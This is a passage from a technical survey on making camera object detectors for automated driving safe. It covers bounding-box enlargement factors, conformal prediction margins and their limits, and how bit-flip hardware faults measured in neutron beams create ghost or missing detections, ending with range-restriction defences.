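At an IoU of 0.7 the factor is 1.86, and at 0.9 it is 1.22. The factor applies to both width and height, so the box's area grows 9-fold at an IoU of 0.5, 3.4-fold at 0.7 and 1.5-fold at 0.9. Solving the formula for $a$ gives the IoU required for a given enlargement, $a=2/(1+k)$. If the vehicle can still drive normally with boxes 1.5 times as wide and high, the IoU must never fall below 0.8.

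### Measuring the enlargement on training images

Most errors are much smaller than the worst case, so a factor based on measurements would be smaller too. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) proposed a way to calculate such factors for pedestrian detection. For each predicted box that doesn't cover its label, they calculate how much wider and taller it would have to be. They then apply the largest width and height factors from the training images to every box in operation. In their example, three boxes need to be 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times as wide, so they make every future box 1.9 times as wide.

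Schuster and colleagues compared this approach with their theorem. They ran the small detector YOLOv5s on training images from the CARLA driving simulator and measured the width factor for cars.

| IoU at least | Worst-case factor | Largest measured | Average measured | Average plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
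| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Most boxes needed little enlargement, but a few needed a lot. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, the largest factor was about ten standard deviations above the average, so a margin of six standard deviations would have failed to cover a car in the images used to calculate it. Even if the measured average and standard deviation were correct for real roads, the general inequality that Schuster and colleagues cite would guarantee only that fewer than 2.8% of boxes need more than that margin. The test also used simulated images that the detector had trained on, and errors on unfamiliar real roads are probably larger.

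The measured factor is safe only if errors in operation are no worse than those in the training images. Cheng and colleagues examined this argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions. They made the very strong assumption that whatever holds for the detector on every training image also holds in operation. The proof still failed until they added the condition that each label contains the whole pedestrian. If a label cuts off an outstretched arm, a box can cover the label and miss the arm.

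The theorem's geometry does not require training images to represent the road, and Schuster and colleagues present the theorem as free of that assumption. But it applies only if the IoU never falls below $a$. Engineers have to infer this minimum from test images, because there is no ground truth for measuring IoU while driving. If they assume a minimum of 0.5, a single box with an IoU of 0.4 can leave part of an object uncovered.

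### Counting the planner's buffer

The planner's buffer already does part of the work, so the boxes can grow by less. With a buffer $X$ on each side of a box of width $W$, the enlargement still needed is

$$k_{\mathrm{res}}=\max\left(k-\frac{2X}{W},\,1\right).$$

For a box 2 m wide and a minimum IoU of 0.7, a buffer of 0.5 m per side lowers the enlargement factor from 1.86 to 1.36, because the buffer adds 1 m in total, half the width of the box. The enlarged box is 2.71 m wide. With the buffer, the planner keeps clear of 3.71 m, the same width as with the full factor and no buffer.

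The same buffer helps less with wider boxes, so a single factor for all cars has to be large enough for the widest. Schuster and colleagues assume a vehicle 7 m long and 2.5 m wide, which appears 7.43 m wide when the camera sees its full diagonal. The buffer then lowers the factor only from 1.86 to 1.72. At a minimum IoU of 0.9, a buffer of about 0.82 m would make any enlargement unnecessary, even for this vehicle.

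The calculation uses metres, but a camera detector outputs boxes in pixels, so the system also needs an estimate of each object's distance. An error in that estimate affects how much the buffer can compensate for. Engineers also have to count the buffer only once. If they have already used it to justify looser tolerances, they cannot also use it to make up for a low IoU or a tracker that reports positions late.

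### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives a margin from a sample of errors. It guarantees that the boxes cover only a chosen share of objects, such as 90%, but it works with any detector and requires no knowledge of how the errors are distributed.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied it to signals beside French railway lines. They set aside labelled calibration images that the detector had not trained on, and paired each signal with a predicted box if the IoU was high enough. For each pair they calculated the shortfall

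$$R=\max\{\hat x_{\min}-x_{\min},\ \hat y_{\min}-y_{\min},\ x_{\max}-\hat x_{\max},\ y_{\max}-\hat y_{\max}\},$$

where the coordinates with hats belong to the predicted box and the others to the true one. A shortfall of 6 means that the predicted box covers the signal if each of its sides moves outwards by 6 pixels.

To miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of signals, they sort the $n$ shortfalls from smallest to largest and use the one at position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up, as the margin for all future boxes. With 99 calibration signals and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is the 90th. A new signal's shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the margin. This holds for any detector, though a bad one needs a wider margin.

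With a target of 90%, the enlarged boxes covered 92% to 99% of the detected signals for three detectors that had no special railway training. The sides of the boxes grew by an average of 35% for YOLOv5m, 53% for DiffusionDet and 81% for DETR.

A fixed margin in pixels enlarges small boxes proportionally more than large ones. Adding six pixels per side hardly changes the box of a nearby truck, but it widens a distant pedestrian's box from 10 pixels to 22. A margin proportional to the box's size avoids this, but can make the boxes of nearby objects too large to be useful.

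*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) varies the margin with the difficulty of each object. The detector estimates the uncertainty of every box coordinate, and the margin is a multiple of that estimate. On BDD, a large set of driving images, this raised the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes from 43% to 46%. At an IoU of 46%, an enlarged box that contains the whole true box still has more than twice its area.

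A stated error rate may apply to each coordinate rather than to the whole box. Ries and colleagues calibrate the four coordinates separately and allow each to fail in 10% of cases. In the worst case these failures fall on different boxes, so the guaranteed coverage for whole boxes is only 60%. The measured coverage was between 69% and 75% in the tests that calibrated only the boxes. With this method, a 90% guarantee for whole boxes requires each coordinate to fail in at most 2.5% of cases.

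In some applications, a box that is too large is also dangerous. The system in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* crops the runway from the camera image, finds its corners in the crop, and uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The calculation becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible, but if the crop is too large, resizing it for the next network blurs the corners. The paper therefore calls a detection robust only if the box contains the whole runway and has a high enough IoU.

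### What a coverage guarantee promises

A coverage of 90% is an average over all objects, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. If 80% of the objects appear by day and 20% at night, boxes that cover 98% of the daytime objects and only 58% of the night-time ones still reach 90% overall. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without assumptions about the data. But engineers can obtain a guarantee for each class by calibrating on each class separately. The same approach should work for night scenes or for objects in the critical area, provided there are enough labelled examples. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 per class, and some classes in their datasets had fewer.

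The average is also over many possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration objects and a 90% target, the true coverage typically varies by about one percentage point between sets, so an unlucky set can leave it below the target.

The method can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ only if the number of labelled objects, $n$, is at least $1/\varepsilon-1$. A rate of one failure in a thousand requires 999 objects, and one in a million requires 999,999. When $n$ is exactly this minimum, the margin equals the largest shortfall in the sample, so one badly drawn label can determine the margin for every box.

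Consecutive video frames don't solve this problem, because they mostly show the same object under the same conditions. Andéol, Fel and colleagues left at least five seconds between frames in which their search had found a signal. Failures on the road can cluster for the same reason. For example, the predicted boxes may leave part of a cyclist with an unusual trailer uncovered in every frame.

A weaker promise allows much smaller boxes. Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether a box covers an object with a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ between 0 and 1 for each image, which falls as the margin $\lambda$ grows. It chooses the smallest margin that satisfies

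$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+1\right)\le\varepsilon.$$

The added 1 stands for a new image with the largest possible loss. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) tested several losses with DETR on COCO, allowing an average loss of 5%. The sides of the boxes had to grow by 58% when the loss was the share of objects not completely covered, but by only 6% when it was the share of the objects' area left uncovered.

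The smaller boxes leave an average of 5% of object area uncovered. They may cut a thin strip off every object, which a planner's buffer can compensate for, or they may miss one object in 20 entirely. The stricter loss is therefore the better choice for collision avoidance, even though it produces larger boxes. Both figures come from the best combination of the other settings. Many combinations produced far larger boxes, some as large as the whole image.

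### When conditions change

The ranking argument works only if new objects come from the same conditions as the calibration objects. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and new examples would not change their joint probability. Suppose engineers calibrate in clear weather and find that a 6-pixel margin gives 90% coverage. If 30% of the shortfalls in fog exceed 6 pixels, coverage in fog is 70%, and engineers cannot tell from the detector's output that it has dropped.

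*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this problem on medical images. The guarantee held on test images from the same source as the calibration images but failed when the source changed, and also when only the mix of classes changed. Driving from a motorway into a town centre could have a similar effect, because pedestrians become much more common and the errors in their boxes may differ from those for cars.

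Ries and colleagues tested a detector trained on BDD on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Coverage was about 70%, above the guaranteed 60%. The experiments split each dataset into calibration and test images, so the margins for CODA apparently came from CODA itself. The result therefore supports recalibrating when conditions change, but it doesn't show that the old margins would still work. Even with recalibration, enlargement corrected a smaller share of badly placed boxes on CODA than on the familiar datasets.

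Recalibration needs labelled images from the new conditions, which may not exist. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) addresses this for a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, by using a second network to make labelled computer-generated images look real and then calibrating on them. Training the second network requires real images from the target conditions, but they don't need labels. The guarantee then depends on how closely the pose network's errors on the altered images match its errors on real ones. Altered images can be easier for the network than real ones even when they look convincing to a person.

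Hardware faults and attacks also break exchangeability. A bit flip in a weight changes the detector, so the shortfalls measured before the fault no longer represent its errors. An attacker can deliberately choose a scene where the detector's error exceeds the margin.

### Objects without a box

All these methods enlarge or merge existing boxes, so they cannot help if the detector outputs no box where a pedestrian stands. Lemma 1 assumes a confidence above the threshold, and the theorem based on IoU assumes some overlap with the object. As the minimum IoU approaches zero, the required enlargement grows without limit.

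The railway study shows that a good coverage figure can hide missed objects. Without special training, YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision of the three detectors, 0.23, but needed the smallest margins. It reported few signals, mostly ones it could locate well, and the 90% guarantee applied only to those. A guarantee for detected objects should therefore always come with the share of objects the detector finds.

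When Andéol and colleagues counted missed signals as well, no margin was large enough to reach the 90% target for YOLOv5m or DETR, because too many images with signals had no predicted box. After further training on railway images, YOLOv5m could reach the target, but only if the sides of its boxes were made about 13 times as long on average. The evaluation counts a signal as covered no matter which box covers it, so the method can make up for a missed signal by stretching a box predicted for something else.

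Lowering the confidence threshold can recover some missing boxes. In their 2025 work on COCO, Andéol and colleagues calibrate the threshold along with the margin. One version aims to keep at least as many boxes as objects in 98% of images, and with DETR it kept an average of 26 boxes per image. This condition ignores where the boxes are, so a false positive can offset a missed pedestrian. The method also doesn't limit the number of false positives.

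## What hardware faults do to detections

Safety margins around boxes only cover errors that a detector makes while its chip works correctly. One flipped bit can fill the output with hundreds of boxes for objects that don't exist, or remove the boxes for every car in view, though most flipped bits do neither. The effect depends most on which bit flips and on the chip's number format.

### One flipped bit

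FP32 stores a number in 32 bits: one for the sign $s$, eight for an exponent $E$ and 23 for a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1. The value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+f).$$

A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so $E$ is 122, or 01111010 in binary. If a particle flips the first of these eight bits, $E$ rises by 128 and the weight grows by a factor of 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Flipping any other bit changes the weight far less.

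| Bit that flips in 0.05 | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| Sign bit | −0.05 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.034 |

A layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so it usually tolerates one weight that is doubled, negated or close to zero, but it can't tolerate a weight of 10³⁷.

Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and nearly all weights lie in that range, so an FP32 weight has one especially dangerous bit out of 32. Intermediate values are often larger. The number 5, for example, has the exponent bits 10000001. Flipping the top bit shrinks the number to almost nothing, but flipping the second gives 9 × 10¹⁹ and flipping the third gives 2 × 10¹⁰. This is consistent with the experiments of Qutub and colleagues, in which almost all the ghost objects caused by weight faults came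 from the top exponent bit, while those caused by faults in intermediate values came from the top three.

An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one of its bits cannot move a weight outside the range set by its scale. With a scale of 0.01, that range is −1.28 to 1.27, and the chip stores a weight of 0.04 as 4, or 00000100. The top bit of a signed integer counts as −128, so flipping it gives −124, which stands for −1.24. The weight now has the wrong sign and 31 times its correct magnitude, but it is still within the range. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults in embedded networks, compares the scale to a shock absorber because it limits the error in this way.

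Among the 16-bit formats, BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32, so the same flip again gives about 10³⁷. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the flip turns 0.05 into about 3,300. In either format, a random flip is twice as likely to hit the dangerous bit as in FP32, but a particle has only half as many bits to hit.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compares number formats by flipping each stored bit with a fixed probability. The accuracy of FP32 and FP16 networks fell to that of random guessing at a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Integer networks tolerated higher probabilities, and networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about 1 in 1,000. In an FP32 network with 10 million weights, a probability of 1 in 100,000 flips about 3,200 bits at once, including about 100 top exponent bits. The comparison ranks the formats, but it doesn't measure the effect of a single soft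 error or cover object detectors.

### How one number becomes a ghost object

Suppose the weight of 1.7 × 10³⁷ belongs to a filter in an early layer. The layer slides this filter across the whole image, so it uses the weight to compute every value in one feature map. Where the weight multiplies an input of 0.5, the product is 8.5 × 10³⁶, and the other terms in the sum become negligible.

Every filter in the next layer takes this map as input and outputs enormous numbers, positive or negative depending on the sign of the weight it gives the map. Many networks then apply ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After two layers, most maps contain either enormous values or zeros, and the camera image hardly affects them.

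In a detector such as YOLOv3, the head turns these numbers into confidence scores with a function that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. A huge positive input gives 1, so the detector reports an object with complete certainty, while a huge negative input gives 0, so it reports nothing. YOLOv3 also calculates the width and height of a box with an exponential function. A corrupted input can make the box larger than the image or shrink it to zero width, and Qutub and colleagues observed both. A false detection with a confidence of 1 outranks any correct box of the same class in non-maximum suppression.

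A fault in an intermediate value starts at one position in one feature map. Each later layer with 3 × 3 filters widens the damaged patch by one position on every side, so ten such layers produce a 21 × 21 patch. If the fault occurs late in the network, it may affect detections in only part of the image. A weight fault affects every position from the start, which helps explain why weight faults were about twice as likely to change the detections as faults in intermediate values.

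Some values grow beyond 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest number FP32 can represent, and become infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN, the code for "not a number". Software can easily check for both, so these cases count as detected uncorrectable errors (DUE) instead of silent data corruption (SDC). A single bit flip can also turn an intermediate value between 1 and 2 into infinity or NaN, because its exponent bits are 01111111 and flipping the top one produces eight ones, the pattern reserved for infinity and NaN.

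### Counting corrupted images

Qutub and colleagues measure the damage with IVMOD, short for Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection. They run the detector on each image with and without a fault, and count the false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) both times. For $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{IVMOD_{SDC}}=\frac{\text{images in which the FP or FN count changed, without infinity or NaN}}{N}.$$

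A second rate, IVMOD-DUE, is the share of images in which infinity or NaN occurred.

The metric counts errors by finding the best overall pairing of predicted and true boxes in each image, accepting a pair if the classes agree and the IoU is at least 0.5. It ignores confidence because a planner may brake for a false positive whether its score is 0.6 or 0.99. The metric is deliberately coarse. One extra false positive counts as much as 300, and a fault that happens to correct an error also counts as corruption. If a fault removes one false positive and adds another elsewhere, the totals stay the same and the change isn't counted.

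They tested YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector RetinaNet in FP32, with 1,000 images each from COCO and the driving datasets KITTI and Lyft. They injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into intermediate values and, separately, into weights. Faults in intermediate values silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of the images, and faults in weights 1.5% to 4.2%. A random flip in a 32-bit value has a 3.1% chance of hitting the top exponent bit, so the rates for weights are close to what would be expected if only flips in that bit corrupted images. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) later reported silent corruption rates of about 1% to 3% for single flips in FP32, using a variant of IVMOD that counts only additional errors. Fewer than 1% of its injected faults led to infinity or NaN.

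All these rates apply only when a bit has flipped, so a rate of 3% does not mean that 3% of the frames on a real drive are corrupted.

When a fault changed the detections, the damage was often large. Each cell in the table gives the average for faults in intermediate values, followed by the average for faults in weights.

| Detector and images | Ghosts added per corrupted image | Correct detections lost | Image area covered by ghosts |
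|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42% / 23% | 37% / 40% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41% / 22% | 63% / 81% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47% / 21% | 60% / 79% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16% / 4% | 0.7% / 1.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25% / 10% | 1.7% / 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33% / 30% | 0% / 0% |

A car with YOLOv3 would probably brake hard because ghost boxes cover most of the road, whereas a car with Faster R-CNN might drive on because the detector misses some of the objects ahead and adds no ghosts in their place. The percentage of detections lost can also understate the danger. On KITTI, weight faults removed 30% of Faster R-CNN's correct detections but cleared 86% of the area its boxes had covered. This suggests that the faults mostly removed large boxes, which usually belong to the nearest objects.

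### Why average precision misleads

Weight faults reduced the AP50 of YOLOv3 on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4%, although they corrupted the detections in only about 3% of the images. The score fell so far because average precision ranks the boxes from all images in one list by confidence, and the ghost boxes had an average confidence of 1.00, compared with 0.52 for the boxes in fault-free runs.

At 59 ghosts per corrupted image, 32 bad images out of 1,000 contain about 1,900 ghosts, which go to the top of the list. Suppose the images show 2,000 cars, the detector finds them all, and all the ghosts have the class "car". Precision starts at zero and rises to 2,000/3,900, or 51%, when the last real car is counted. The smoothing step assigns this value to every recall level, so the average precision is 51% instead of 100%. The drop is larger for rare classes. With 200 cyclists and 600 ghost cyclists,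 the average precision would be 25%, and the mean over classes gives each class the same weight.

If the same ghosts had low confidence, they would fall at the end of the list and hardly affect the score. But the planner would still have to deal with every ghost above the detector's confidence threshold.

For Faster R-CNN, average precision errs in the other direction and makes harmful faults look harmless. Faults in intermediate values corrupted the output for 0.7% of the KITTI images, and on average those images lost a third of their correctly detected road users. This is about 0.2% of the detections across the whole test set, and AP50 changed by less than 0.1%.

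### Bits that stay stuck

The tracker may discard a ghost detection that appears in only one frame, so Qutub and colleagues also tested permanent faults on video. They held a random exponent bit at 1 while YOLOv3 processed 126 consecutive Lyft frames, about four seconds of driving. They did this for 1,000 bits in weights and 1,000 in intermediate values. The rates below are scaled to cover all 32 bits of each number, since flips outside the exponent had shown no relevant effect.

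A ghost counts as persistent if it covers a pixel in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. At 30 frames per second, 15 frames last half a second, which is the study's estimate of the time in which a vehicle has to react to a false target. To allow for movement, the rule also counts ghosts up to 50 pixels away from that pixel.

Stuck bits caused persistent ghosts in 3% of cases for weights and 1.8% for intermediate values. Ghosts that covered more than 15% of the image occurred in 2.9% of cases for weights and 0.9% for intermediate values. If the stuck bit was the top exponent bit of a weight, the probability of a persistent ghost was 96%, and the ghosts filled more than 80% of the image on average. A tracker that waits for three consecutive detections would accept them. Persistent misses were much rarer, at least for this one detector and video.

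Soft errors in stored weights can also persist. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose network predicts lanes, the vehicle ahead and the car's path. They ran it in closed-loop simulation, where a wrong output changes how the car drives and therefore the network's next input. They flipped two bits at a time because common ECC memory corrects only one.

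Random flips caused no collisions, but the car came dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of the runs, compared with none without faults. Flips chosen by a search algorithm caused collisions in most runs. The random flips changed only sign bits, which turns 0.05 into −0.05, for example (see the first table), so these results don't show what random flips in the exponent would do.

### Measuring failure rates in a particle beam

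Researchers measure how often faults occur by placing a running chip in a neutron beam. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and about 13 pass through each square centimetre per hour at sea level. The ChipIR beam in the United Kingdom delivers about 3.5 million per square centimetre per second. One minute in the beam corresponds to 1,844 years of natural exposure, according to *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025).

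Dividing the number of errors by the number of neutrons per square centimetre gives the cross-section $\sigma$, the size of an imaginary target that causes an error whenever a neutron hits it. Multiplying by the natural flux $\Phi$ gives the failures in time (FIT), the expected number of failures per billion hours:

$$\mathrm{FIT}=\sigma\times\Phi\times 10^9.$$

Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, tested two small detectors on Google's Coral accelerator. Both had a cross-section for silent errors of about 55 × 10⁻⁹ cm². At a flux of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, this gives 715 FIT, or one silent error per chip every 160 years of continuous operation.

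The calculation is valid only if each error comes from a single neutron, as it would in normal use. A beam that is too strong could hit the chip twice during one image and produce combinations of errors that practically never occur on the road. For this reason, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs in their neutron test of graphics processors, reported in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

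The FIT rate also depends on altitude, so a reported rate is incomplete without it. In 2024, Fleck, Pereira and colleagues tested an obstacle detector for unmanned boats in a neutron beam (*Assessment of Radiation-Induced Soft Error on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*). For the same chip and software, they calculated 34.3 FIT for silent errors at sea level and 308.6 FIT at Lake Titicaca, about 3,800 metres up in the Andes. The rate is higher at the lake because there is less air above it to absorb neutrons.

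The beam caused 77 silent failures, including missed obstacles and detections of obstacles that weren't there. The detector was 16.4% more resilient when run on several processor cores instead of one, but with so few failures, a difference this large could easily be chance. By contrast, *Radiation-Induced Soft Error Assessment of a Multithreaded MobileNet CNN Model* (2025) found that splitting an image-processing network's work into parallel threads made critical faults up to five times as frequent, based on more than 31,000 runs on a multicore chip.

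### When one particle corrupts many numbers

Flipping one bit in software is a good model of a particle hitting one memory cell. In a graphics processor (GPU), a particle can also hit the logic that distributes the work. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 called warps, and a single fault in the shared control logic can corrupt the whole group's results.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed two data-centre GPUs, the Tesla K40 and V100, to a radiation beam while the GPUs ran YOLOv1, YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and plain matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a detector's computation. Most of the faulty multiplications produced more than one wrong element, often a whole rectangular block.

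They then looked for a software model that reproduces the beam results. They injected faults into YOLOv3 in four ways: flipping one bit, replacing one value with a random number, replacing a value in all 32 threads of a warp with random numbers, and replacing those 32 values with zeros. In FP32, single-bit flips changed the output in 2.9% of cases, compared with 25.7% for all four kinds together. Zeros in all 32 threads changed it in only 4.0% of cases, which is encouraging for range restriction, the subject of the next section.

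All four combined produced nearly the same share of critical errors (errors that change the detected objects) as the beam did. Single-bit flips alone underestimated this share by a factor of 8.66 in FP32 and 3.53 in FP16. The injections used only video frames that had already led to critical errors in the beam, so the percentages may be too high for ordinary frames. Even so, the IVMOD results are best read as rates for memory faults. The risk to detections can be several times higher when a particle strikes a GPU's logic.

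Error-correcting code (ECC) did little against the critical errors. For YOLOv1 on the K40, 8% of the silent errors were critical with ECC off and 61% with ECC on. For Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 5% to 25%. The group's conference paper, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (2022), reports that ECC lowered the total number of silent errors to 21% of its previous level for YOLOv1 and to 13.6% for Faster R-CNN. For every 100 silent errors without ECC, YOLOv1 would then have had 8 critical ones without it and 13 with it, and Faster R-CNN 5 and 3. ECC mainly removed errors that would not have affected the detections anyway. (The longer paper says that the totals fell *by* these percentages. In that case, ECC would have multiplied YOLOv1's critical errors by six, which is hard to believe.)

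ECC can still be useful. The experiment covered only the GPU's core, where ECC protects registers and caches. It did not test main memory, where a flipped exponent bit does lasting damage because the weights are stored there between frames.

Crashes and hangs were more frequent than silent errors for every network on the GPUs. ECC increased crashes and hangs by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits in the same word. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative rates to protect business secrets, so their results don't give a FIT rate for either GPU.

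### Small errors on an integer chip

The Coral accelerator calculates with 8-bit integers in a systolic array, and its input buffers have no ECC. When neutrons corrupted a convolution on it, usually only one element of the result was wrong. In 91% of cases, the wrong value was off by 1, for example 81 instead of 80. The larger errors were powers of two, consistent with a single flipped bit.

An error of one step rarely changes a detection, because it can do so only if it affects a score close to the confidence threshold or a box that non-maximum suppression barely keeps or discards. Rech Junior and colleagues call an error critical if it changes the number of objects or their classes, or moves a box so far that its overlap with the correct result falls below 50%. Across six configurations of the two detectors, only 0.51% to 4.73% of the silent errors were critical.

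SSD MobileDet had the highest share, at 4.73%, compared with 0.69% for SSD MobileNet V2. MobileDet's output contains half as many numbers, so each one matters more. Multiplying these shares by 715 FIT gives about 34 FIT for MobileDet and 5 FIT for MobileNet V2. In a fleet of one million cars that each drive for an hour a day, MobileDet would have a critical error about once a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on the FIT target in the vehicle's safety case.

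Detectors were more vulnerable than image classifiers on the same chip, with about three times the cross-section for silent errors. A classifier outputs only one score per class, whereas a detector must also get each box's coordinates right. Retraining MobileNet to recognise 14 classes instead of 90 lowered its cross-section by about 40%. Rech Junior and colleagues recommend training only on the classes the application needs. However, a version with two classes had more errors than the one with 14.

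Silent errors outnumbered crashes on the Coral by roughly a hundred to one, while crashes were more common than silent errors on the GPUs. A watchdog that restarts a frozen program would therefore catch a large part of the faults on the GPUs but almost none on the Coral.

### Faults in the circuit itself

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) stores the layout of its circuit in configuration memory. A bit flip there can disconnect a wire or change a logic function, and the circuit stays wrong until the system rewrites the configuration. For a detector, this kind of soft error therefore acts like a stuck bit. *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (Libano, Rech and colleagues, 2021) reports neutron-beam tests in which the researchers reran the same image after each wrong output, and the error always came back.

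A small network for recognizing handwritten digits was equally accurate when built in FP32, FP16 and INT8. The INT8 circuit used 64% less of the chip than the FP32 version, leaving less for a neutron to hit, and its cross-section was 72% smaller. It also ran faster, and on average it completed more than six times as many runs between failures.

For a camera with a fixed frame rate, the factor of six overstates the improvement. The configuration memory is exposed to neutrons all the time, including while a fast circuit waits for the next frame, so the relevant measure is failures per hour, which fall by a factor of about 3.6. Measuring failures per hour also reverses another of the study's results. A fully parallel design used 130 times as much of the chip as a minimal one and had 133 times the cross-section, but it was so fast that it completed seven times as many runs between failures. At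 the same frame rate, it would fail 133 times as often per hour.

The FP16 circuit had fewer errors than the FP32 circuit but twice as many critical ones, meaning errors that changed the recognised digit. For every 100 errors in the FP32 circuit, there were 78 in the FP16 circuit and 28 in the INT8 circuit. Critical errors made up 7% of the total in FP32, 18% in FP16 and 15% in INT8, or about 7, 14 and 4 errors respectively. The sign and exponent take up a larger share of each number in FP16 than in FP32, so a random bit flip is more likely to cause a large error.

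In *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, Brown (2026) applies this kind of test to a real detector on a current chip. The Versal combines processors with programmable logic and has a space-grade version. Brown trained YOLO models of several sizes to find aircraft in satellite images, ran them on AMD's ready-made accelerator design, and injected random faults into the configuration memory. Up to 9% of the faults froze the system or silently corrupted the output, depending on the accelerator's settings and the model's size. Brown also exposed the system to a proton beam to check how well injected faults predict the chip's behaviour under radiation.

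In a second, custom-built YOLO circuit, 2.55% of the random faults had an effect. This percentage also depends on how much of the chip a design occupies, so it doesn't prove that custom circuits are safer. Brown then applied triple modular redundancy, which builds three copies of a circuit and takes a majority vote on their outputs. This reduced the percentage to between 0.5% and 0.65%. Voting can't correct faults in parts that the copies share, and three copies need at least three times the hardware, which many small computers don't have.

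Newer manufacturing processes also help. Libano and colleagues tested the same 8-bit circuit on a 28-nanometre and a 16-nanometre FPGA, and the newer chip's cross-section was about a tenth of the older one's. FIT rates from older chips can therefore be much too high for current ones.

### Results on newer detectors

Most of these measurements involve old detectors, such as Faster R-CNN (2015) and YOLOv3 (2018). The top exponent bit is dangerous because of the number format, so the danger applies equally to a current detector that runs in FP32 or BF16. The *Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach* of 2023 and the format comparison of 2026 confirm this on other networks. For detectors that run in INT8, the Coral results of 2022 are encouraging, but they come from two small models on one type of chip.

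More recent beam tests have used newer versions of YOLO, mainly for applications in space, where protons are a major source of faults. NASA tested YOLOv5 on the SAKURA-I AI accelerator with 200 MeV protons. *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit* (Badat, 2025) reports tests with 66 MeV protons on an Intel Myriad X running YOLOv7-tiny and a one-layer network designed to make the spread of errors easy to trace.

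Less is known about transformers. *Global Clipper* (2024) addresses hardware faults in transformer-based detectors. Coelho and colleagues exposed six vision transformers on the Coral to neutrons, but these were classifiers for 64 × 64 pixel images. The transformer layers had the highest error rate. Errors in the patch embedding, the step that cuts the image into tiles and encodes them, were more likely to change the result. Using convolutions in this step lowered the error rate, so a hybrid design may be more robust than a pure transformer.

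The balance between ghosts and misses depends on the detector's head, so it could differ in a design such as YOLO26. YOLO26's NMS-free head returns at most 300 boxes, so it could produce fewer ghosts than the detectors used by Qutub and colleagues, which could return up to 1,000. But 300 ghosts with a confidence of 1 would fill the list and exclude every real object.

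## Limiting values inside the network

Most faults that ruin a detector's output do so by producing a huge value somewhere inside the network. Without faults, the values in each layer stay within a fairly narrow range, so comparing them with stored limits is enough to detect a huge one. Range restriction uses this check and replaces any value outside the limits. The replacement is still moderately wrong, but the network usually tolerates an error of that size, and the computer doesn't have to repeat any calculation.

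### Recording the range and enforcing it

The best-known version is Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) introduced in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. It places its checks after activation functions, the steps such as ReLU that follow a layer's sums:

1. Run the fault-free network on about 20% of the training images, and record the smallest and largest output of each activation function.
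2. Insert a check with these two bounds after the activation function, and after any pooling, reshaping or concatenation step that directly follows it.
3. In operation, replace every value outside the bounds.

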